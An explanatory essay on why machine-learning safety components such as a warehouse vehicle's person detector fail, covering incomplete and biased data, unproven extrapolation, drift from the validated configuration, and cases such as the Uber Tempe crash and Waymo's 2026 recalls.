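# Why machine-learning safety components fail: incomplete or biased data, unproven extrapolation, and drift from the validated system

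## Learned safety components and what validating one claims

In machine learning, engineers build software by training it on examples instead of writing the rules that turn inputs into outputs. They choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that changes the weights until the model's outputs match the examples. A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from this training. Engineers build such components into cars, medical devices and factory machines, sometimes where a wrong output can injure someone. Whoever approves such a machine has to judge, from tests on limited data, how the component will behave over years of use. That judgement can be wrong because the data were incomplete or biased, because a situation arises that is unlike any in the data, or because the system in use differs from the one engineers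 tested.

### Safety functions and safety components

A safety function is a task that a machine performs to keep people from harm. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) takes its wording from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. That standard defines a safety function as one intended to bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Because the event must be specific, "keep the staff safe" is too vague to be a safety function, but "stop the vehicle before it hits a person in its path" is precise enough to design for.

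In this invented example, a driverless vehicle carries pallets around a warehouse. A camera on its front takes twenty images a second, and a short program resizes each image and evens out the brightness. A trained neural network then scores every region of the image from 0 to 1 for the presence of a person. If any score in the zone ahead reaches 0.5, a hand-written controller applies the brakes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, lists this type of component, a vision system that detects humans, among the AI devices that can affect a machine's safety.

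European law has two differing definitions of a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the AI Act's definition. A safety component is now a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or endangers the health and safety of persons or property when it fails or malfunctions. It fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the first criterion depends on how the provider describes the product, while the second applies regardless of that description. The amendment also excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience and the like, unless its failure would endanger people. The person detector meets both criteria, whereas a program that shortens the vehicle's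 routes would normally fall outside the definition.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, defines a safety component more narrowly. It covers a physical or digital part, including software, that serves a safety function and whose failure endangers people, but only if the maker places it on the market independently and the machine can function without it or with a normal component in its place. If a specialist firm sells the person detector as an add-on, both laws treat it as a safety component. If the vehicle's manufacturer trains the detector in-house and ships it only in its own vehicles, the detector falls outside the Machinery Regulation's definition, although the vehicle as a whole must still meet that Regulation's health and safety requirements.

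Both texts matter for such a vehicle. The AI Act's definition still helps determine which AI in machinery counts as high-risk, but the technical requirements for that AI will be in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's wider definition is more useful for engineering, because the harm to a worker hit by the vehicle does not depend on who sold the camera.

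### Data, operating conditions and the validated version

Developers divide their data by use. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish training data, used to fit a model's learnable parameters, from what the Act calls validation data, used to adjust everything else about the model, and testing data, used for an independent evaluation at the end. For the warehouse detector, the developers use training data to fit the weights, then try several thresholds on a separate set of images and settle on 0.5. Once the threshold is set, they run the finished detector on the test images and count its misses. If they change the threshold because they dislike the count and then run the same images again, those images have become tuning data and no longer give an independent result.

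Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, point out that "validation" in machine learning means the developers' own repeated checks during training, which they use to calibrate the procedure, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A safety assessor may therefore take a developer's report of good "validation accuracy" as much stronger evidence than it is. It is safer to call the data used for these checks "tuning data".

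The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) draws the usual distinction in safety engineering between verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, to its specification, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its safety purpose. Verifying the person detector might mean confirming that it misses no more than a stated share of people in the test images. Validating it means establishing that the vehicle, with this detector and these brakes, protects the people who work around it. A detector can pass verification but fail validation if, for instance, the specification covered only standing adults and night-shift workers spend much of their time kneeling at the lower shelves.

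Neither check means anything without a stated operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, speeds, users and other conditions the designers intend the system for. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The invented vehicle's domain could be lit indoor aisles with dry floors, speeds up to two metres a second, and adults on foot.

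What an assessor approves is then a whole configuration, the validated version, and the weights are only one item in it. The preprocessing belongs to it, because a different way of resizing images changes the numbers that reach the network. So does the threshold: raise it from 0.5 to 0.7, and a worker whose image scores 0.6 no longer stops the vehicle, although nobody has touched the network. The hardware belongs to it too, meaning both the camera, whose lens and sensor shape every image, and the processor, which can round numbers differently or deliver its answer later. Finally there is the operational design domain, since a test result for lit indoor aisles does not describe a loading ramp in the rain. (A component that goes on learning in service has no such fixed version, and the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists safety components of that kind among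 those for which third-party assessment is compulsory.)

### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional safety engineering, engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each resulting harm is, choose safeguards, and write requirements for what each safeguard must do. They design and build the system to meet those requirements, then verify and validate it against them. Many industries collect the evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The process is usually drawn as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm, construction at the bottom, and verification and validation up the right arm, so that each level of testing corresponds to a level of written requirements.

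A light curtain, an older device for the same job as the detector, is a row of light beams across an opening. Its specification can be close to complete: when an object interrupts any beam, the device must cut the motor's power within fifty milliseconds. An engineer can trace that requirement back to a hazard and forward to a circuit or a few lines of code. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for the camera, because it would have to state, in terms of pixel values, what all images of people have in common and all images without people lack.

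Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that machine learning breaks an assumption in the safety standard for road vehicles. They drew on earlier work by Spanfelner and others, who had noticed that the standard assumes a full specification of each component's behaviour. A training set used in place of that specification is necessarily incomplete. They asked, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" and suggested that there may be none. People seem to grasp such categories partly through examples, so rules alone will not capture them. If that is right, the missing specification is not an oversight by developers, and may be the reason for using machine learning on the task.

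According to the National Academies, a traditionally designed component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That set will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. For example, a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 different forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Almost all of these are meaningless noise, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber the examples in any dataset.

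Any claim about inputs between the training examples therefore assumes smoothness, meaning that an input between examples should get an answer between theirs. If the training images show a worker at four and six metres, the detector should also find one at five. This assumption is often reasonable, though the National Academies add that smoothness is inherently difficult for some learning methods. The assumption also does not help with a worker lying on the floor if every person in the training images is upright.

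Salay and colleagues argued that a learned component can still be partly specified. The top-level requirement, to identify the pedestrians whom the vehicle must not harm, can be complete and traceable to a hazard. Engineers can specify what data they need and check the dataset against that specification. They can also write partial rules for the output, such as discarding any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. The National Academies likewise want designers to state how much training data a component requires and along which dimensions the data must vary, which for the warehouse would include posture, clothing, distance and light. They also recommend that a separate verification and validation team draw up its own data requirements. These measures narrow the gap between the requirement to identify people and the output for a particular image, but the component still learns that link from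 examples. Training is designed to produce good agreement with those examples, so that agreement verifies very little.

Some error is also normal in a learned component, unlike in a light curtain. The National Academies note that researchers regard a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as excellent, while safety standards provide for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The first figure counts errors per image, while the second usually counts failures per hour of operation. A single missed frame also need not cause a collision, since the next arrives a twentieth of a second later, though a person who is hard to detect in one frame is usually hard to detect in the next. Even with those allowances, the gap is enormous, and the committee concluded that statistical learning alone is essentially unable to close it. The rest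 of the machine therefore has to allow for detection errors.

### The argument for approval and how it fails

Approving the warehouse vehicle means moving from "the detector missed few people in the test" to "the detector will miss few people at work". The step needs three premises:

1. The data represent the conditions of use.
2. Performance measured on the data carries over to conditions that the data lack.
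3. The system in service is the system that engineers tested.

It also assumes that the test is large enough to measure the error rate and that the brakes work. If all these assumptions hold, the test result is a fair forecast of performance in service.

Incomplete or biased data violate the assumption that the data represent the conditions of use, which requires both representativeness and completeness. Representativeness means that situations occur in the data in the same proportions as in use. Completeness means that every relevant situation, and every relevant combination of conditions, appears often enough. Improving one can worsen the other. Suppose that one frame in 50,000 in use shows someone kneeling behind a pallet. A representative sample of 100,000 frames will contain about two of these, too few to tell whether the detector works on kneeling people. Adding 3,000 staged pictures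 of kneeling workers fills that gap but changes the proportions, so an unweighted average over the enlarged set no longer estimates the error rate in use.

No dataset is complete, and the carry-over premise has to cover whatever is missing. When that premise fails, the problem is unproven extrapolation. A model extrapolates when it gives an output for an input outside the training conditions, the range of situations that the training data cover. The detector does this without warning because the network turns every image into scores, including an image of a worker in a silver cold-store suit when the data contain no such suit. The National Academies hold that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, and that this coverage is hard to define for images because every image is far from every other in raw pixels. They also want the system to detect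 novel inputs, which is hard to do reliably. The lack of any evidence that the detector works on the silver suit is enough to stop the argument, so an assessor who objects does not have to show that it fails.

When a system drifts from its validated version, engineers can no longer claim that the system in service is the one they tested. In behaviour drift, someone changes the system. For example, a supplier sends retrained weights, or a site manager raises the threshold because the vehicle keeps stopping for no reason. In performance drift, the model stays the same but the error rate changes because conditions have changed, such as when the warehouse replaces yellow uniforms with dark ones. If the new conditions lie outside the operational design domain, the validated version is no longer running, because the domain is part of that version. If they lie inside it, every item of the configuration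 may still match the approval papers, but the old data no longer match present use. Engineers call any such difference between development data and data in use a distribution shift, whether it was there on the first day or came later.

One event can invalidate several premises at once. If the owner sends the vehicle to an unlit yard, the data do not represent the yard, nobody has shown that the test result carries over to it, and the approved operational design domain excludes it. We keep the premises separate because each needs different evidence. Comparing the dataset with records of the site helps test the data premise. The carry-over premise needs new tests or a theoretical reason to expect the same performance. The same-system premise needs an exact record of what engineers tested and what is now running.

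### Coding errors, hardware faults and attacks

Safety engineers had named many kinds of failure before learned components arrived. According to ISO/IEC, when safety functions existed only in hardware, engineers focused on random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out or breaking. As software took over, they shifted their focus to systematic failures. These follow deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures, and only changing that cause can remove them.

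A detector's repeated failure to detect kneeling workers resembles a systematic failure more than a random one. The same image run through the same configuration will normally produce the same miss on every vehicle in the fleet, so a second identical detector gives no protection. A reviewer could find a coding error, such as swapping the height and width of the detection box, by comparing the code with its written design. The detector's failure has no faulty line to find, since the program that multiplies weights and pixels can be correct. The remedy is different data, retraining or a restriction on use.

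Salay and colleagues made a slightly different distinction. They accepted that faults in a training set or learning algorithm are specific to machine learning, but held that the resulting failure, an incorrect output for some input, is the same as in most software. A later road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, addresses a related problem. According to the National Academies, it covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities. The kneeling worker example fits this description well because nothing in the vehicle has broken.

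The National Academies reproduce an example of a deliberate attack in which a tiny, carefully computed change to a photograph of a school bus led a well-known network to classify it as an ostrich, although the two pictures look identical to people. A warehouse intruder might similarly wear a printed pattern designed to lower the detector's score. Such attacks may exploit the same weakness that causes accidental misses, but they differ in how often they trigger it. Testing can try to estimate how often ordinary use produces difficult inputs, whereas an attacker searches for the worst input and uses it repeatedly.

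Published lists group the challenges in other ways. The introduction to the ISO/IEC report mentions training data that miss important cases, models that overemphasise common data, and behaviour that moves away from what engineers tested, all of which fit easily under the premises. But one of its chapters groups risk factors under headings such as level of automation, transparency, the environment, malicious inputs, hardware and the maturity of the technology. Another lists problems of verification and validation, including the lack of a prior specification, limited test coverage, unpredictability and drift. The National Academies list five challenges: the statistical nature of learning, poor coverage, the difficulty of recognising unfamiliar inputs, the opacity of large models, and attacks.

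Opacity appears on both lists, but a model that nobody can interpret may still satisfy all three premises. It may have good data behind it, extrapolate well and run unchanged for years. Opacity removes one way of checking the premises, because an engineer cannot find a missing case by reading the weights, as a reviewer might by reading ordinary code.

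## Incomplete data: conditions missing from the dataset

Completeness and representativeness are separate properties of a dataset. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's developers film every aisle for a month. The frames represent ordinary work well, but if no lamp failed that month, the set is incomplete because it contains no dark aisle. A second team instead lists postures and lighting conditions and photographs one staged scene for each combination. That set is complete with respect to the list but unrepresentative, because workers kneeling in the dark appear as often as workers standing in good light.

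Nobody can check a dataset for completeness in general. Developers check it against a list of conditions that somebody wrote, at a level of detail that somebody chose, and most of the difficulty in measuring completeness comes from that list. (A group of people who do appear in the data, but too rarely, raises the related problem of bias.)

### Combinations and pairs

Suppose the developers describe every scene by eight conditions, such as posture, clothing, light, distance and how much of the person a pallet hides, and allow four values for each. That gives 4 to the power of 8, or 65,536, possible combinations. Staging even ten images for each would take more than 650,000 photographs. A ninth condition would raise the number of combinations to 262,144.

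Software testers have long faced the same growth in combinations, and they often settle for a weaker target called pairwise coverage. Every value of each condition must appear at least once with every value of every other condition. Eight conditions with four values each form 28 pairs of conditions, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 448. One scene fixes all eight conditions and therefore covers 28 of these combinations. Covering all 448 takes at least 16 scenes, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

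Covering all pairs will expose a fault that two conditions trigger together. If the detector always misses people who kneel in dim light, at least one scene in the set contains that pair, and the detector will fail on it. A fault that needs three conditions can go undetected. The eight conditions have 3,584 triples of values, and thirty scenes can cover at most 1,680 of them, so more than half go untested. For example, kneeling, dim light and dark clothing might appear together in pairs but never all in the same scene.

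A single scene per pair of conditions also provides only one trial. A detector that misses a person in those conditions three times in ten will pass that trial seven times in ten. Pairwise coverage also counts only the listed conditions. If steam from a cleaning machine hides people but nobody listed steam, the dataset can reach full pairwise coverage without containing any steam.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

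The Good-Turing estimate gives some idea of how much the data have left out. Alan Turing devised it during wartime codebreaking, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Developers sort every encounter with a person into a type, count the types that occurred exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of encounters. The result estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. If 200 types occurred exactly once in 100,000 encounters, that chance is about 0.2 percent.

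Any one of the 100,000 encounters could have come last. It would then have been new only if no other encounter shared its type, which is true of exactly 200 of them, or 0.2 percent. The next encounter therefore has about a 0.2 percent chance of being of an unseen type, so a vehicle that meets 500 people a day should expect about one such encounter every day.

The estimate assumes that encounters are independent draws from a mix that stays the same, but video frames are not independent. A worker who crosses the camera's view for three seconds produces sixty frames, so if the developers count frames, a type that occurred once appears to have occurred sixty times, and the estimate falls towards zero. Footage from one summer has a similar defect, because the mix changes when workers start wearing winter coats.

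The estimate also depends on how the developers define a type. If they distinguish only four postures, each will probably have occurred thousands of times, and the estimated chance of encountering a new type is zero. If they distinguish all 65,536 combinations in the same footage, perhaps 9,000 will have occurred once, and the estimate is 9 percent. Both calculations are correct. Ideally, types would be defined by the features that change the detector's behaviour, but a network may respond to features that no person would think of listing. The estimate also does not measure danger, since it gives a worker carrying a balloon the same weight as a worker lying in the aisle. How the detector would behave in either case is a separate question about extrapolation.

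### Measuring both properties in aviation

Aviation has gone further than most fields in asking for quantitative evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects applicants to show that their data are both representative and complete over the operational design domain, but its guidance does not set the measures or thresholds. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a two-step check and tried the first step on experimental neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. These networks take only a few numbers as input, including the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time until they are closest, so the problem is much easier than one with camera images.

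The first step tests whether the data are representative, one input at a time. Engineers choose a target distribution for each input, using operational records if they have any, and otherwise reference simulations, a physical assumption or expert judgement, in that order of preference. They divide the input's range into bins, require at least one sample in every bin, and compare the share of data in each bin with the target share. The main comparison is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over all bins, where P is the target share and Q is the observed share. It is zero when the shares agree and grows when data are scarce in bins with a large target share. The suggested thresholds are below 0.05 for an excellent match and 0.50 or more for a failure.

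They had first tried the chi-squared test, a standard test of whether data fit a distribution. It was useless here because its statistic grows with the size of the dataset. With 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data for each of the two networks, the test rejected even the time to closest approach, which fits its target almost perfectly (a divergence of 0.0002).

For relative altitude, the data covered 89.65 percent of the bins, but their divergence from the target distribution was 1.04, a clear failure. The simulated aircraft were mostly within 500 feet of each other in altitude, whereas the target distribution extended 2,800 feet in each direction. However, the target was an assumption, and Stefani and colleagues concede that real encounters also concentrate at small altitude differences, so part of the failure may be due to the choice of target.

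The second measure, Cramér's V, rescales the chi-squared statistic so that it doesn't depend on the number of rows. Altitude scored 0.168, rated "good", but that value looks too low. Under the paper's formula, V squared cannot be smaller than the share of the target that lies in empty bins, and nearly empty bins add almost their full share. A V of 0.168 would therefore mean that less than about 3 percent of the target lies in empty or nearly empty bins, which is hard to reconcile with data bunched so tightly within such a broad target. The paper also describes V as normalised by the degrees of freedom, which would shrink it about tenfold with 100 bins. If the published value includes that step, the formula alone gives about 1.7, and the altitude data fails on both measures.

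The second step tests completeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) had worked out this test a few months earlier, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, on the network for vertical manoeuvres. They divided the network's five inputs into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced two inputs to a single bin each, which left 192,000 combinations. These inputs were the intruding aircraft's vertical speed, which their simulations held fixed, and the advice the system had given a moment before.

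Next they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can close about 533 feet in ten seconds. With ten seconds left and a 100-foot margin for a near-collision, an altitude difference above 633 feet is therefore too large to matter. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations. Their rule requires at least one data point in each. The existing data, which was not collected for this purpose, covered 6,455 of the original 192,000 combinations (3.36 percent) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62 percent).

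So a dataset can have data in every bin for time to closest approach, and match the target for that variable almost exactly, while almost all the combinations that include it have no data. The two studies set slightly different ranges for the inputs, but that can't explain such a large difference in their results. The method's most useful output is probably the list of the 74,415 missing combinations, because engineers can turn each one into a new scenario and run it.

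A dataset could score 100 percent on the reduced table without containing a single intruder that climbs or descends, as real ones do. Stefani and colleagues fixed the input for vertical motion because their own scenarios had fixed it. Collapsing that input and one other removed far more combinations than the later cut from 192,000 to 76,416, which they present as conservative because physics justifies it. They do recognise another limit, that a data point in a combination shows only that someone exercised the system there, not whether it behaved correctly.

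Their rule is also stricter than the guidance seems to require. According to the later paper, EASA anticipates coverage of pairs. The three inputs that still vary have 11,120 pairs of bins and 192,000 full combinations, so covering every combination takes about seventeen times as much work.

The paper's procedure checks representativeness first, because adding data to correct the proportions would change which combinations are present. But adding scenarios afterwards for tens of thousands of rare combinations will disturb the proportions again, so both steps may have to be repeated many times. Keeping separate test sets, one to estimate error rates and one to cover the conditions, would avoid the conflict.

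A two-year project for EASA had already met this tension. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis tried out assessment methods on air-traffic speech, photographs of aircraft damage and collision-avoidance tables. The project's summary, *MLEAP Final Report* by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concluded that developers must amplify rare cases for a model to learn them, and that this makes the data less representative. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, and no method tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods' results were "fuzzy" and needed expert interpretation, and those for speech were not helpful. In the report's view, an objective measurement requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena, and a developer who knew these would have little need for the measurement. These are the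 contractors' opinions and not EASA's position, but they rest on practical trials. The later work by Stefani and colleagues gets around the obstacle only by assuming the extent and the distribution.

### Operating conditions derived from the data

If experts can't list all of a system's operating conditions, engineers might define them from data instead. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that experts' descriptions of an operational design domain are often incomplete for complex systems. Experts can usually state the range of each condition, but it is almost impossible to write down in advance how the conditions depend on one another, especially where weather is involved.

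Their method represents each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are its measured conditions, and surrounds it with a bell-shaped zone of influence. A new situation receives a score between 0 and 1 from every recorded point, depending on how close it is. To combine the scores, the method subtracts each one from 1, multiplies the results together, and subtracts the product from 1. If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give 0, the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8. A situation belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which engineers set using recorded situations they held back and a stated allowance for wrongly excluding valid ones. If a situation known to lie outside the domain reaches the threshold, the method shrinks the nearest zones until it no longer does.

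The method first removes near-duplicates, so a situation that occurred a thousand times extends the boundary no further than one that occurred once. The boundary therefore shows which conditions the data cover, but not how often each occurred. For the warehouse, it could show that the recordings include dim light and fast driving but never both together, which a table listing the range of each condition separately would not show.

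A boundary drawn around the data cannot show that the recordings are complete, because it will contain nearly all the data by construction. It can exclude conditions missing from the data, which helps if the vehicle can recognise when it has left the boundary. But this works only for conditions that somebody measured. If nobody recorded steam in the aisles, the boundary has no dimension for steam, and a steamy aisle can fall inside it.

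### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, switching between classes, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the investigators tied to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

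People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so this case was foreseeable. The crash is good evidence that a development programme can omit a common condition, but it is weak evidence about datasets, because the investigators' finding concerns the design and doesn't establish what the training images contained. More pictures of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification more stable, but they would not have added the possibility of crossing away from a crosswalk to the software that predicted where people go. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

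### Waymo's flooding and construction-zone recalls

Missing data may not explain the events that led Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, to recall its driving software in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo stated that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

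The car detected the water, which does not fit the simplest explanation, that its software had never learned to recognise a flood. The training data may still have included too few deep floods for the software to tell them from puddles. The requirements may have specified that the car should slow for water, but not when it must stop. Or the planning software, which chooses the car's movements, may have treated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous than continuing. Each explanation is consistent with Waymo's description of the defect, that the car may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause empty.

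FOX 7 Austin also reported that, in early May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at water that human drivers were crossing without trouble. A dataset labelled only "flooded" and "dry" would appear to cover both incidents. The labels need to record whether the car can get through, which is much harder to judge from a picture.

Waymo's interim remedy worked whatever the cause. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars may operate, instead of enlarging the dataset.

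The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and involved two groups of events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works that they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Missing data could explain a failure to recognise the zone, but a wrong priority is a planning fault, and the "and/or" leaves it unclear how much each contributed. The report's cause field is again empty. The software remedy does not show which fault was responsible either, because it improved recognition, changed the priorities and lowered the speed together.

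In an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo also mentioned features designed to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. These details suggest that the problem lay more in the rules for moving off than in an inability to see buses.

By 29 June Waymo had installed the construction-zone remedy on all its driverless vehicles. On 5 November three of its cars entered another active closure, on US Route 101, and the next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing recurring incursions despite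 corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes but was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

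The November closure may have differed from the earlier ones in a way the new software had not encountered, or the update may have left the planning fault in place. Either way, the company had "freeway construction zone" on its list by June at the latest, with thirteen documented examples, but that did not mean every such zone was covered.

### Whether completeness is a reasonable demand

Safety engineers can require data that sufficiently covers the identified hazards, rather than every condition. If nobody can list every condition, a regulator who insisted on complete data would approve nothing. For each hazardous event, such as the vehicle striking a person in its path, engineers ask which conditions could plausibly make the detector miss someone, and they require enough examples of those. These conditions include posture, clothing and light, but not the brand of the pallets unless the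 wrapping looks like a uniform. Stefani and colleagues applied the same idea to a table of numbers when they removed aircraft that could not collide.

The reply is right about what a developer can be asked to do, but it is weaker than it sounds. Uber's engineers surely knew that a car can hit a pedestrian, but their design omitted an ordinary circumstance in which this happens. Identifying a hazard therefore does not identify the conditions in which it arises, and a list of those conditions has no natural end. A developer who relies on the reply should also estimate what the list leaves out, for example by applying the Good-Turing method to supervised trials, with the types of condition fixed beforehand. The developer should also keep the vehicle out of conditions the data do not cover.

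There is still disagreement over which combinations of conditions to test. If every combination is required, testers must work on some that may never occur in use. Sampling in proportion to expected use reduces the expected number of failures sooner, but it may miss a rare and deadly combination. For a component that stops a vehicle in front of people, it seems sensible to fully cover the few conditions that engineers have linked to severe harm and sample the rest in proportion to expected use.

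### Synthetic data

Many of the missing scenes are dangerous, expensive or rare, so developers create them by rendering images, simulating encounters or altering real recordings, for example by darkening a photograph. Galibert and colleagues describe amplifying a test set this way as a means of widening its coverage, provided that the definition of the operational design domain controls what developers add. For the warehouse, a renderer could produce 3,000 images of workers kneeling behind pallets overnight, each with an exact label.

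A large dataset can still miss many conditions. The 1.97 million rows of simulated collision-avoidance data covered only 2.62 percent of the relevant combinations, because the simulations kept producing similar encounters. Synthetic data help most when engineers generate them from a list of missing conditions.

A simulation also contains only what its makers put into it. In the vertical simulations the intruder always flew level, and in the horizontal ones the pilot's own aircraft always flew at 865 feet a second. The software performed the avoidance manoeuvre automatically about thirty seconds before the closest approach, whereas a human pilot might react late or turn the wrong way. Such a simulator can supply data for every combination of conditions on a list, but it will rarely reveal a condition missing from the list, because the same people usually wrote the list and the simulator.

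Synthetic images can also differ from real ones in appearance. A renderer may draw cleaner edges than a cheap camera records, or leave out the smear of a dirty lens. A detector trained on rendered images of kneeling workers may then find kneeling workers very reliably in other rendered images but much less reliably in real ones. Even if the detector scores highly on synthetic test images, an assessor needs separate evidence that it performs well on real camera images.

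Developers can get some of that evidence by comparing the detector's results on real scenes and rendered copies of them. Suppose they stage 300 real scenes and render each one with the same postures, light and distances. If the detector misses 3 of the rendered workers and 30 of the real ones, the renders are no substitute for real scenes, however many the developers make. If the two counts are close, and the detector misses largely the same scenes in both sets, the developers have some reason to trust the renders in similar conditions. The comparison is hardest to make where synthetic data would be most useful, because developers cannot safely stage dangerous scenes such as a worker falling in front of a moving vehicle.

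## Biased data: skewed samples and the failures they hide

A dataset is biased when the way people collected, recorded or labelled it makes it differ from the real world in a consistent direction. Chance errors tend to average out as a dataset grows, but bias does not. If the warehouse team films only the day shift, ten more months of filming will add no footage of other shifts. Bias is most extreme when a condition is missing altogether, but a dataset can also misrepresent conditions it includes.

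### Kinds of bias

Selection bias occurs when some cases are more likely than others to enter the dataset. If the team films from nine to five and most restocking of the low shelves happens at night, the data will contain few crouching workers. Measurement bias occurs when the instrument records some cases less accurately than others. A camera that sets its exposure for bright ceiling lamps may record dark overalls as a featureless patch, and taking more pictures with it would add little information about the people wearing them.

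Label bias is a consistent difference between the labels and what the developers want to predict. For example, annotators might draw boxes around standing workers but skip anyone half hidden by a pallet. Training then penalises the detector for finding the hidden workers. If the test labels omit them too, detecting a hidden worker counts as a false alarm and missing one doesn't count as an error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes another form of label bias, which comes from training on a convenient substitute for the quantity that matters.

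A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the dataset but not in the world. Shortcuts usually result from the other biases. Training favours any feature that reduces errors on the examples, whether or not the developers intended it. If everyone in the training images stands on a yellow walkway, yellow paint may raise the detector's score for a person.

### Bias and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, without implying a moral judgement. A sensor that always reports pallets as ten centimetres closer than they are is biased, but it is not unfair to anyone. Unfairness concerns how a system distributes harms and benefits among people, and it can arise without a biased sample. For example, a detector might miss children more often than adults because they are smaller, which would put children at greater risk even if they appeared in the dataset as often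 as they do on the street.

The two problems coincide when skewed data leads to errors that harm a particular group of people. Both can also be assessed with the same measure. Studies of pedestrian detectors often report the "equal opportunity difference", which here is the difference between two groups' miss rates. However, a small difference is not enough for safety. A detector that misses 10 percent of both groups has a difference of zero, but everyone would be safer with one that misses 1 percent of one group and 3 percent of the other. A safety case therefore needs a limit on each group's miss rate as well as on the difference.

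### Why the detector passes its test

Suppose the warehouse requires reflective vests during the month of filming, so everyone in the 50,000 images of people wears one. In training, the network can learn to recognise either bodies in all their postures or a bright stripe. The stripe is easier to learn and appears in every image of a person. The developers test the detector on 10,000 of the images, chosen at random and kept out of training. Everyone in these images wears a vest too, and the detector finds 99 percent of them. A month after approval, a visiting lorry driver without a vest walks into the aisle. Because the image contains no stripe, the score stays below 0.5 and the vehicle doesn't brake.

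Randomly splitting the data into training and test images protects against a model that has memorised individual pictures, but not against a skew in the collection process, because both sets come from that process. Another 10,000 test images from the same month would only make the developers more confident in a misleading test score. Their best clue might be that a vehicle keeps stopping for vests hanging on a hook.

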